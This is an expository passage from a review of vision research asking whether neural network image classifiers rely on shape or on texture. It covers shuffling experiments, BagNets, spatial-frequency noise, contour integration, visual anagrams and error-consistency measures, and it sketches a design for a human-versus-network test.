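*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) used shuffled patches to disturb shape while keeping local texture. But every border between two patches creates a straight edge that was not in the photograph. Many units in earlier layers respond to such edges, so a network could fail because of the added edges rather than the broken contours.

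Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying only the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled photograph. The table gives relative accuracies.

| Network | Grid | Borders added to original | Pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4 by 4 | 0.809 | 0.548 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8 by 8 | 0.540 | 0.069 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 by 8 | 0.554 | 0.344 |
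| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

Shuffling always did more damage than the borders alone, so false edges don't explain the whole effect. But with the finest grid, the borders accounted for about half of the ordinary ResNet-50's loss and about two thirds of the loss with modern training. Some of the loss from borders is real damage to shape, because they also interrupt contours. Even so, the ordinary network's 0.276 is not a pure measure of its reliance on local shape.

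Another possible explanation for the improvement with modern training is that some techniques give networks practice with incomplete objects and sharp, straight borders. CutMix, a common one, pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle. The ordinary ResNet-50 was trained with neither. Of the other 11 networks, the eight trained with CutMix scored between 0.437 and 0.758 for local shape, and the three whose listed training settings didn't include it scored between 0.217 and 0.423. This pattern is only suggestive, because the networks differ in many other ways and Burgert and colleagues had to piece the settings together from several places.

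With an 8 by 8 grid, modern training made ResNet-50 much more tolerant of shuffling but hardly any more tolerant of added borders. Practice with straight edges therefore can't be the main reason it handles shuffling better, though practice with isolated pieces of objects still could be. Training two networks identically, except that only one uses CutMix, would show how much CutMix contributes.

The choice of photographs also favours high scores. For most categories, the researchers picked the images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and they added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. Such images probably contain several clear clues, so losing one matters less. After texture was smoothed, average relative accuracy was 0.62 on all of ImageNet, compared with 0.795 on the selected photographs. The full ImageNet test also required finer distinctions, such as between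 breeds of dog, which could explain part of the difference. Losing local shape still reduced relative accuracy more, to an average of 0.24, so the selection probably made texture look less important without changing which of the two mattered more.

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) uses a related test that shuffles irregular cells instead of squares, and removes texture with smoothing designed to preserve edges. The irregular cells don't produce a regular grid of lines, but their borders still create false edges.

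### Comparing alterations of equal strength

A larger problem is that a 6 by 6 shuffle and a bilateral filter may not remove equal amounts of useful information. If one alteration removes most of what identifies a dog and the other removes very little, the network's accuracy on the two will differ whatever features it relies on. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to put the alterations on a common scale in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*.

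They described each image with a fixed set of measurements of its detail at different scales and in different regions. They then calculated how far apart the categories were, compared with how spread out the images were within each category. If J is the ratio of these two quantities, their index of damage is

damage = 1 − J for altered images / J for original images

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of each alteration, then compared accuracies at similar levels of damage. They used Gaussian blur to remove texture. To disrupt shape, they replaced shuffling with a smooth warp, which bends the image without cutting it.

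In one study, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping when the damage was similar. The study concludes that these networks rely more on texture than shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The switch from warping to blurring matters as much as the change in scale. Warping keeps contours continuous, so an ear may become crooked but still has an outline. Blurring removes fine texture, but it also weakens small contours such as whiskers and the edges of an eye. A network that relied on small pieces of contour would therefore cope fairly well with the warp and badly with the blur, as these networks did.

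The damage index also has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues chose the combinations of measurements that best separated the 800 original images, then used the same images as the undamaged baseline. With up to 512 components for 800 images, some of that separation could be accidental, and almost any alteration would reduce it, even one that left the objects easy to recognise. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but the researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the chosen measurements and alterations.

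The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Both sets of results fit networks that depend heavily on fine local patterns, and neither pair of alterations can cleanly separate a short contour from a piece of texture. An experimenter could separate them by drawing objects with the same small contours but different surface patterns, then removing the contours and the patterns separately while keeping the amount of fine detail constant.

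### Classifying from small patches alone

BagNets, the networks with small receptive fields from the previous section, can't use certain visual information even when the images contain it. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built them in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, which keeps the receptive fields small. It gives each small patch a score for every label, averages the scores over all patches and chooses the label with the highest average.

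The average ignores where the patches are. Suppose a patch with a wheel adds 4 to the evidence for "bicycle", a saddle adds 1 and part of the frame adds 1. A picture of five loose wheels gives 20, while a picture of a whole bicycle, with two wheels, a saddle and a frame, gives 10. If both pictures have the same number of patches, the loose wheels have the higher average and count as better evidence of a bicycle.

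The network still does well. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17 by 17 patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

Such small patches can still contain more than texture. The most informative ones included flamingos' beaks, typewriter keys and the place where a groom's suit meets his neck. A beak is a local shape, and a row of keys could count as shape or texture. For the tench, a large fish, the most informative patches often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

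BagNets can classify images using only small patches, but ordinary networks may not use patches in the same way. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge covered separate parts of a photograph, first one at a time and then together. If covering one part lowers a BagNet's evidence for a label by 2 and covering another lowers it by 3, covering both should lower it by 5, as long as the parts are far enough apart. If a network uses the relationship between the parts, the drop could be more or less than 5. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

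VGG-16 also scored 90.1% on original photographs and 79.4% on versions with scrambled layouts but the same local pattern statistics. People find the scrambled images much harder to recognise. However, the scrambling method matches Gram matrices, as style transfer does, so it may suit networks better than people. The method doesn't work properly for ResNets, whose stronger interactions suggest that they use more of the layout. VGG-16 therefore provides the strongest case for describing an ordinary network as a collection of patch detectors, but it is a poor guide to newer networks.

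Shuffling could also hurt a network that ignores arrangement entirely, such as a BagNet with 33-pixel patches. In a 6 by 6 grid with pieces 37 pixels wide, a 33-pixel patch fits inside a piece at only 5 positions in each direction, or 25 of about 1,369 positions overall. About 98% of the patches would cross a border and contain parts of two or more pieces, so the network could fail badly although it has never used the arrangement of an object's parts. A low score shows that a network needs intact patches larger than the pieces allow, whether those patches contain contours, texture or both.

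### Adding noise at one scale of detail

Another approach measures what scale of detail an observer needs, which avoids having to define shape and texture. Spatial frequency describes this scale as the number of light and dark cycles across an image. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cycle is 8 pixels wide at 28 cycles per image and 4 pixels wide at 56. Doubling the frequency raises it by one octave, as in music.

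Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20%. They then added noise in one of seven frequency bands, centred at 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Fourteen people, who had no time limit, and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories.

For each band, the researchers found how much noise brought accuracy down to 50%. If a little noise is enough, the observer must rely on that band. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to these sensitivities and measured its width at half its height. They call the range of frequencies under the curve the observer's "channel".

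| Observer | Width of channel | Highest frequency divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 octave | 2 |
| ViT-B, the narrowest network | 2.30 octaves | About 5 |
| ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training, the widest | 5.98 octaves | About 63 |

People's channel ran from about 28 to 56 cycles per image, the same width as in earlier experiments with letters and stripes. Noise made of much coarser or finer patterns had little effect on people but could ruin a network's accuracy. People and networks therefore differ in which noise makes them fail, even when they recognise the clean photographs equally well.

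The exact widths are less certain. The bands were an octave apart, and a curve one octave wide falls to a sixteenth of its height one octave from its peak, so the human estimate depends mainly on one or two bands. The 50% threshold could also make some networks' channels look too wide. If a network barely reaches 50% on the grey, low-contrast images without noise, a little noise in any band will push it below the threshold. Its channel would then look wide even if the network only had trouble with the unfamiliar images. Dividing each accuracy by the same network's accuracy without noise would reduce this problem.

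Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Width alone explained 29% of the differences in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. These correlations don't show that the human channel is specific to shape. The edge of a cat's ear and the hairs on it can contain the same frequencies, so noise in that band hides both. Subramanian and colleagues also note that adding noise to a band and filtering it out give different results in people.

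Many later networks came closer to people. In *VFA*, Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to more than 1,200 networks. They found that larger networks tended to have narrower channels, as did those trained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. One version of a transformer called BEiTv2 matched the human curve. Image classifiers therefore don't have to have channels as wide as those in the 2023 study.

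Networks with narrower channels also tended to be more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, noisy photographs and other altered images, though the correlation between channel width and accuracy was modest, at −0.4. This raised the possibility that a human-like channel would make networks more robust. There was already reason to doubt this, because adversarial training widened networks' channels while making them more resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes.

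Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the idea by changing what networks rely on. Among networks trained to match activity in the visual areas of the human brain, those that relied more on the human band were better at resisting misleading changes, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The researchers then trained other networks on images in which only the human band kept its normal structure. These networks relied more on that band, but they were no more resistant, and sometimes less so. Their internal activity also became little or no more like the brain's. A network can therefore use the same scale of detail as people without processing it as they do.

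## Testing whether networks join edges into outlines

An observer can detect every short edge in an object's outline without registering the shape the edges form. For example, people see 12 short lines spaced evenly around a circle as a ring if each line runs along the circle, but as a burst of rays if each is turned by 90 degrees on the spot. Both figures contain two lines at each of six angles (0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees), so a program that only counted edges at each angle couldn't tell them apart. It would also have to relate each line's angle to its position or to its neighbours.

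In vision science, contour integration means joining separate fragments into one line. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people detected a contour much more easily when its fragments lined up. In recordings from animals, cells in V1 responded strongly to aligned fragments, and there is also evidence of contour integration in V4.

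Recognising a shape also depends on how longer stretches of contour fit together. The curve units in InceptionV1 join short lines into arcs, but a later layer could use those arcs to identify a bear regardless of whether the ears are on the head.

### Silhouettes, figurines and outlines

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on pictures that people can recognise only by shape. Both networks were trained on ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often each network's top five labels included the correct one for the shape.

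| Pictures | VGG-19 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's surface | 8 of 40 | Not tested |
| Photographs of glass figurines | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Outlines, black on white | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Silhouettes, black on white | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

The filled silhouettes included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with a zebra's stripes. VGG-19's top five answers included the correct shape for seven of the 20 artifacts but only one of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that many artifacts have a distinctive part, such as the head of a hammer, whereas animals differ more in proportions, such as the length of the neck compared with the body.

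The networks did far better with black silhouettes than with outlines, even when both showed the same objects. When the researchers traced the outlines of the 40 silhouettes, VGG-19 recognised only three. People see the area inside a closed outline as the object, but some of the network's answers, such as "hook" and "safety pin", suggest that it may have treated the line itself as the object. It also often answered "envelope", probably because photographs of envelopes contain thin dark lines on white.

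Colour also affected the scores, although changing it does not alter a silhouette's shape. The number of correct answers fell from 20 to seven when the silhouettes were white on black, and to nine when they were red on white. The low scores on outlines and figurines are therefore partly due to unfamiliar surfaces.

The errors on black silhouettes were more informative. One picture showed a bear with an outline made mostly of straight lines. People recognised it easily, but VGG-19's top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but a different overall shape from a bear. Baker and colleagues proposed that the networks use the angles and curvature of short pieces of contour but ignore how the pieces fit together.

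### Rearranging parts and roughening edges

To test this idea, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other, they left the parts in place and gave the whole outline small sawtooth edges. One group of ten students wrote down what they saw in the first version, and another group of ten did the same for the second.

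| Silhouettes | VGG-19, top five | People, one second | People, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (24 other objects for people) | 6 of 6 | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Sawtooth edges | 0 of 6 | 91.7% | 96.7% |

VGG-19 correctly identified all but one of the rearranged objects, which most people could not recognize. Its one miss was close, since it labelled the shirt "sweatshirt". It failed completely with the other change, which people hardly noticed. Baker and colleagues concluded that these networks have access to local relations between edges but not to an object's global shape.

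The contrast is striking, but it rests on six pictures and one network. The scoring also favours the network, which had five guesses while people wrote down one answer. One person described the rearranged violin as pieces of a broken guitar, so people sometimes recognised the parts but didn't accept the arrangement as an object. The sawtooth edges also added many new edges at the scale of curly fur. VGG-19 often answered with breeds such as poodles and curly-coated retrievers, so the new edges may have contributed to its errors, along with the loss of the old ones.

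These results don't show that networks have no access to global shape. The correct label received 2.26 times as much probability for intact silhouettes as for rearranged ones, so rearranging the parts had some effect, although it also changed the contours where they joined. Baker and colleagues distinguish between information that a network doesn't use and information that it doesn't have, and their tests mostly measure use.

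### Shuffling features inside the network

Shuffling pieces of a photograph adds false edges and cuts through parts of objects. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) avoided both problems by shuffling the network's activations instead of pixels.

The researchers first trained a base network whose units each received input from only a small patch of the image, in some versions as small as 11 by 11 pixels. The network's last convolutional layer produces a list of activations for each position in the image, describing the patch there. They then fixed the base network's weights and trained a second network that could combine these lists from across the whole image. If the arrangement of the patches is useful, the second network should do better when the lists are in their proper places than when they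 are shuffled.

The researchers trained separate networks on 75,471 human sketches, 37,322 photographs of animals, and ImageNet. With the lists in their original places, the second network greatly improved accuracy on sketches when the base network's patches were small, but improved it only slightly on the photographs. When the researchers shuffled the lists in the same way for every image, accuracy improved less on sketches and not at all on photographs. A control network with the same number of added layers helped only slightly, because its 1 by 1 filters could not combine different positions. The benefit therefore came mainly from combining positions, and some of it depended on how they were arranged.

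They also trained the second network with the lists in their proper places and shuffled them only after training. This reduced performance slightly on animal photographs but greatly on sketches. Shuffling only neighbouring positions did much less harm than shuffling the whole image.

ImageNet fell in between, because its categories vary so much. For each category, Farahat and colleagues divided the network's F1 score after shuffling by its F1 score before. F1 falls when the network misses images of a category or wrongly puts other images there. With 11-pixel patches, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed were among the least affected categories, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. This matches the difference Baker and colleagues found between animals and artifacts.

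Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use arrangement, and do so more when surfaces carry less information. But these networks learned it from thousands of sketches, whereas Baker and colleagues tested networks on sketches after training them only on photographs. The arrangements were also fairly local. Even for sketches, enlarging the base network's patches beyond 47 by 47 pixels made little difference. A patch of that size covers only about 4% of the image, which is enough for a part such as a wheel or a face but usually not for the outline of a whole object.

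### Similar inside, different answers

In *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) compared photographs, line drawings and simplified sketches of the same 42 objects. In an online experiment, 480 people each named pictures of only one kind. They recognised nearly all the photographs and drawings, and slightly fewer of the sketches. A VGG-16 trained on ImageNet did well on photographs but poorly on drawings and sketches.

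The researchers also compared activations inside the network. For each layer, they calculated how much the activations differed between every pair of photographed objects, then did the same for the drawings. The two sets of differences are similar if pairs that produce very different activations as photographs, such as a cup and a dog, also do so as drawings. They were surprisingly similar in the middle layers, but the similarity dropped sharply in the later layers. Sketches showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

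A layer with one unit is enough to show how a network can have high internal similarity and still give wrong answers. Suppose the network labels an image "envelope" if the unit's activation is below 10, "cup" from 10 to 15, "cat" from 15 to 18.5, and "dog" above 18.5.

| Object | Photograph: activation and label | Drawing: activation and label |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 12, "cup" | 2, "envelope" |
| Cat | 18, "cat" | 8, "envelope" |
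| Dog | 19, "dog" | 9, "envelope" |

The differences in activation between objects are the same for both kinds of picture: 6 between cup and cat, 7 between cup and dog, and 1 between cat and dog. The internal structure therefore matches exactly, but every drawing gets the wrong label because the activations for drawings are all 10 lower. Changing the thresholds would correct the labels without changing the unit.

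In a similar experiment, Singer and colleagues kept the early and middle layers of VGG-16 fixed and trained the later ones on about 50 drawings for each ImageNet category. The network then recognised drawings about as well as photographs. The middle layers had therefore already contained enough information to recognise drawings, but the later layers hadn't used it properly. The network still recognised the simplified sketches poorly.

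This experiment weakens the case that such networks lack information about drawn shapes, but it doesn't show that the information concerns the whole outline. The line drawings depicted the same objects as the photographs, so many of their short contours would match too. The sketches changed the contours and proportions more, and for them the internal similarity was lower and the retrained network performed worse.

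### Joining lines and dots

Lonnqvist and colleagues tested contour integration more directly by breaking outlines into fragments. They used photographs of everyday objects in 12 categories, including cups, boots, lamps and bananas, with four objects per category. A program extracted the contours and marked them with short lines that followed the contour in one set of images, and with dots, which have no direction, in the other. The researchers called the dots phosphenes, after the spots of light people can see without light entering the eye.

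Both sets had nine levels of fragmentation, from as many elements as would fit without overlapping (100%) down to 12% of that number. Twenty-five people saw the lines and another 25 saw the dots. Both groups also saw complete contours and colour photographs. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and the participant chose one of the 12 categories.

The researchers tested 1,038 networks, about half of which they had trained themselves. For 621 networks that output ImageNet labels, they translated the labels into the 12 categories. For all 1,038, they also trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the activations in the second-to-last layer, using 120 other fragmented images for each condition.

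Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of elements. For people, the fitted line was

accuracy = 0.29 × ln(x) − 0.51

where x is the percentage of elements. The next table gives the accuracies on this line and on the corresponding lines for pre-trained networks. Guessing would give 8.3%.

| Elements shown | People | Networks, with trained classifier | Networks, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
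| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

People and networks with a trained classifier performed about equally well with the fewest elements, but additional elements helped people much more. Almost all the networks recognised the complete contours and photographs well, so the gaps caused the difficulty.

The participants saw the sparsest images first and the complete ones last, so they could have learned the objects along the way. To check this, the researchers tested ten new people on only the 100% level, the complete contours and the photographs. Their accuracy at 100% was no different from the main group's. With five people for each type of element, this control could have missed a small effect of practice, but a large one is unlikely.

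People were much better with lines than with dots. The networks also did better with lines, but by a smaller margin on average. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy integration bias. A network that scores 60% with lines and 50% with dots has an integration bias of 10 percentage points. Networks with a larger integration bias tended to be more accurate on the task overall and more resistant to ordinary image distortions.

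Some of this relationship follows from how integration bias is defined. A network that guesses in both conditions has a bias of about zero, which can become positive only if the network becomes more accurate with lines. Lines also give more information than dots, because each line shows the contour's angle at one point. An observer could match these angles and positions to a stored pattern without joining the lines, so the advantage for lines is consistent with contour integration but could also arise without it.

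### The effect of very large training sets

The size of a network's training set was the best predictor of its accuracy on the fragmented objects, with a correlation of 0.81. The amount of computation per image was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.33. The type of network made little difference. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% accuracy and vision transformers 31.2%.

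Even with trained classifiers, networks began to approach people's accuracy only after learning from about 5 billion images. Averaged over all the conditions, including complete contours and photographs, people scored 59% and the best network scored 55%. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text, came close to people's accuracy without a trained classifier when given the same instructions as the participants.

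The role of training data is well supported for smaller training sets, because Lonnqvist and colleagues trained networks of the same designs on sets ranging from about 500 images to the 13.6 million in a larger version of ImageNet. For larger sets, they relied on networks built by others, which differ in more than the number of training images. Many of the largest sets pair images with text and include a wider variety of pictures, possibly including drawings and logos with broken lines. The correlation therefore doesn't show that 5 billion photographs like those in ImageNet would have the same effect, and it doesn't rule out that fewer, better-chosen images could.

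A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet together with images fragmented into lines and dots recognised fragmented objects better and had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, but it recognised ordinary photographs slightly less well. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that contour integration leads to shape bias. However, adding only dots also raised shape bias above that of the stylised network, so practice at joining directed lines can't be the only explanation. Training on objects shown without their surfaces could also contribute, although training on complete contours had little effect.

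### The same pieces in two arrangements

Fragmented outlines remove most of an object's surface. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses images that keep the surface and change only the arrangement of its pieces. Each visual anagram has 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another.

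They made the pieces with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in small steps to match a description. At each step, the model calculated changes that would make the current image more like a wolf, and changes that would make the same pieces, rearranged, more like an elephant. The program moved the second set of changes back to the pieces' original positions, added it to the first and updated the image. After many steps, the same pieces could form either animal.

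A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both images correctly, so always answering "wolf" scores nothing. With nine categories, random guessing would get about 1.2% of pairs right (1/9 × 1/9). Doshi and colleagues define a network's configural shape score as the percentage of pairs it gets right.

Among 86 trained networks, scores ranged from near zero to near human level. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar ImageNet accuracies, 76.4% and 75.0%, but the one trained on labels had a configural shape score of 23.6%, while SigLIP, trained on images with text, scored 77.8%. Requiring a network to get both images right widens such gaps. If success on one image didn't affect success on the other, the two networks would get about 49% and 88% of individual images right, which is still a large difference.

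Adversarial training and training on stylised images both raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on this score. A network can therefore rely less on texture without getting better at using the arrangement of parts.

Rearranging the pieces changes which edges meet, so a network could use the borders between pieces as a shortcut. BagNets have small receptive fields that can cross these borders, but they scored close to chance, so local patterns at the borders were probably not enough to solve the task. However, BagNets might have failed because of the painted style, so this control would be more convincing if they could recognise ordinary pictures in the same style.

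Doshi and colleagues also tested the distance over which DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1%, needed to combine information. Its score fell sharply when they restricted attention in a middle layer to patches no more than one or two steps away (each patch is 14 pixels wide), but hardly changed when they blocked those patches and allowed only more distant ones. DINOv2 therefore relies on relations between distant parts of the image, at least for these pictures. Restricting attention to nearby patches had less effect on the label-trained transformer with the low score.

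Comparing the networks gives less clear evidence of what produces this ability. SigLIP and DINOv2 were trained on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, which may also have included more paintings. Testing every network on single objects painted in the same style, where the pieces don't have to form a second object, would show how much exposure to paintings contributes.

### Geometric concepts without objects

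People can also see relations between lines that don't form a familiar object, such as whether two lines are parallel or a figure is symmetrical. *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts* (Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on 43 such concepts, using a test psychologists had designed for people with little or no schooling. Each item has six pictures. Five share a property, such as being symmetrical, and the task is to pick the one that doesn't.

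The networks couldn't be given this instruction, so the researchers compared the activations for the six pictures and took the picture whose activations were least similar to the others as the network's answer. Chance accuracy is 16.7%. Of five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 did best, with 40%. Deeper versions of ResNet did no better. In early tests of transformers, a vision transformer scored 48% and DINOv2 scored 50%.

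Upadhyay and colleagues compare ResNet-18's 40% with 90.7% for the Mundurucu, an indigenous group in the Amazon, and 62.8% for American children aged three to six. But the two human figures seem to be the share of the 43 concepts on which each group did better than chance (39 for the Mundurucu and 27 for the children), not accuracy. The Mundurucu's overall accuracy can't have been 90.7%, because it was 84% on their best group of concepts.

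Comparing accuracies on the same concepts gives a smaller gap. ResNet-18 was right on 75% of the items about Euclidean geometry, such as intersecting lines, and the Mundurucu on 84%. On geometrical transformations, such as rotations, the network scored 12.5% and the Mundurucu 35%. Both had their highest accuracy on the same group of items and their lowest on the same group. Each of these groups has eight items, so one item changes the network's score by 12.5 percentage points.

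The method also gives the networks a different task from the people's. A person who notices that five figures are symmetrical can ignore other differences between them, but a similarity calculation includes every difference that affects the activations, so a network could represent symmetry and still fail. As with the drawings, training a simple classifier on the activations would test whether they contain information about symmetry.

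### Building a small fragmented-outline test

A useful version of this test needs only a drawing program, a trained network and a few dozen volunteers. Start with 12 kinds of everyday object that people name consistently and four silhouettes of each. Trace every outline and mark evenly spaced points along it. Then draw four versions, using the same points and the same total amount of ink:

| Version | What it contains |
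|---|---|
| Lines on the outline | A short line at each point, following the outline |
| Dots on the outline | A dot at each point |
| Offset lines | The same lines at the same angles, moved alternately a few pixels inwards and outwards |
| Offset dots | Dots moved by the same amounts |

The offset versions address the main weakness of comparing only lines with dots. Moving a line sideways keeps its angle but breaks its alignment with its neighbours. The offset dots show how much harm the change of position does by itself. Turning the lines by 90 degrees would also break the alignment, but it would make the angle wrong at every point, which would harm even an observer that never joins lines.

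Suppose people get these invented results:

| Elements | On the outline | Offset | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Dots | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

The offset lowers people's accuracy by 20 points more with lines than with dots, which suggests that they use the alignment. A network that used each line's angle and position separately should lose about the same amount of accuracy in both rows. The spacing should keep accuracy well above chance and well below 100%, or there will be little room for a difference to appear.

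The human control should establish that volunteers can recognise the objects when nothing is missing. After the fragmented trials, volunteers should view the complete outlines, and the analysis should exclude any object that most of them can't identify. No one should see the same object in two fragmented versions, because recognising it once makes it easier to recognise again. With four groups of volunteers, each group can see every object once, with the versions rotated between groups. Each trial should show a picture for 200 milliseconds, follow it with visual noise, and offer the 12 names as answers. Volunteers should practise first with other objects.

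A fair test gives the network the same 12 choices and includes the complete outlines as well. If the network fails on those, its failure on fragments isn't evidence about whether it can join them. Training a simple classifier on the network's activations, using fragmented versions of other objects, can then show whether the network has information that it doesn't use when choosing its own labels.

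Forty-eight images per version are too few to test a single network. At an accuracy of around 50%, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, and the comparison of all four versions has a standard error of about 14 points if the results vary independently. A difference of 20 points would then be weak evidence. Testing the network on ten times as many objects reduces that standard error to less than 5 points, and the volunteers can still see a sample of 48.

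## Comparing mistakes and the image regions that matter

Equal accuracy doesn't show that a network and people use the same features. Suppose a network and a group of volunteers both name 80% of a set of fragmented outlines correctly. The network might fail on every boot, while the volunteers fail on outlines with a gap at an important corner. If they used the same features, images in which those features are hard to make out should be difficult for both, so they should tend to make mistakes on the same images.

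*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) builds a test on this reasoning. It treats shared mistakes as necessary for a shared strategy, but not sufficient. Two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps, and the toy digit readers made the same mistakes although one counted bright squares and the other detected a bar. Shared mistakes are necessary only if the images cause the errors. Two people who use identical features but sometimes click the wrong answer by accident will do so on different images.

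### Error consistency

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. Like the Fleiss' kappa used earlier, it measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed chance.

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A kappa of 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they are right and wrong on the same images.

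Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly, and on 80 of the images they are either both right or both wrong. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect that kind of agreement on 68 images by chance.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 (64) | 10 (16) |
| Person wrong | 10 (16) | 10 (4) |

Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same agreement. Here the network behaves as if it had copied 37.5% of the person's results.

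Kappa can't be high when the person's and the network's accuracies differ a lot. If the person is right on 80 of 100 images and the network on 95, they agree on at most 85, which happens when the network's five errors are all among the person's 20. Chance agreement is 0.77, so kappa can't exceed 0.08/0.23, or 0.35. If the network makes no errors, kappa is 0 whichever images the person gets wrong. Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right about half the time. Kappa then equals the share of copied answers even when the network's accuracy differs from the person's, although a very accurate network can't have copied many.

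Kappa also varies a lot from sample to sample. Klein and colleagues measure this by repeatedly drawing images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculating kappa each time. In their simulations, even with 400 images, 95% of the values spanned a range about 0.2 wide. They conclude that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but that many published differences between networks are too small to be reliable.

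### From the first comparisons to a benchmark

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to the images with conflicting shape and texture.

| Pair of observers | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The brain-inspired network CORnet-S was among the best predictors of activity in monkeys' brains, but it made almost the same mistakes as an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

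The conclusion may be right, but these images can't provide much evidence for it beyond the shape bias itself. If the shape counts as the right answer, a network that usually names the texture is wrong on most of the images. If a person names 78% of the shapes and a network names 12%, which is close to some of the figures reported earlier for people and a ResNet-50, their kappa can't exceed 0.07, even if they find the same images hard. Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison. People were right on 75% of them and the networks on 54% on average, which allows a kappa of up to 0.56. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes, but not on line drawings.

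*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a benchmark called model-vs-human. Five of its 17 sets of images contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylised photographs and images with conflicting clues. The other 12 contain photographs that were blurred, rotated, overlaid with noise or altered in other ways, most of them at several strengths. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory, each after seeing an image for 200 milliseconds followed by visual noise. Several people saw the same images, so the benchmark can compare people with each other as well as with networks. Its overall score averages kappa over people, then over the strengths of each alteration, then over the sets.

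The best of the study's 52 networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the image sets, but people still agreed with each other about which images were hard much more than they agreed with networks. More accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting clues, but not on the other 12 sets.

The limit on kappa could explain part of this difference. People were more accurate than the networks on the five sets, so a better network came closer to their accuracy and could reach a higher kappa. On the other 12, the best networks were already more accurate than people, so further improvement lowered the highest kappa they could reach. But accuracy doesn't explain why, on sketches, CLIP and a few other networks trained on very large collections shared more mistakes with people than with ordinary networks.

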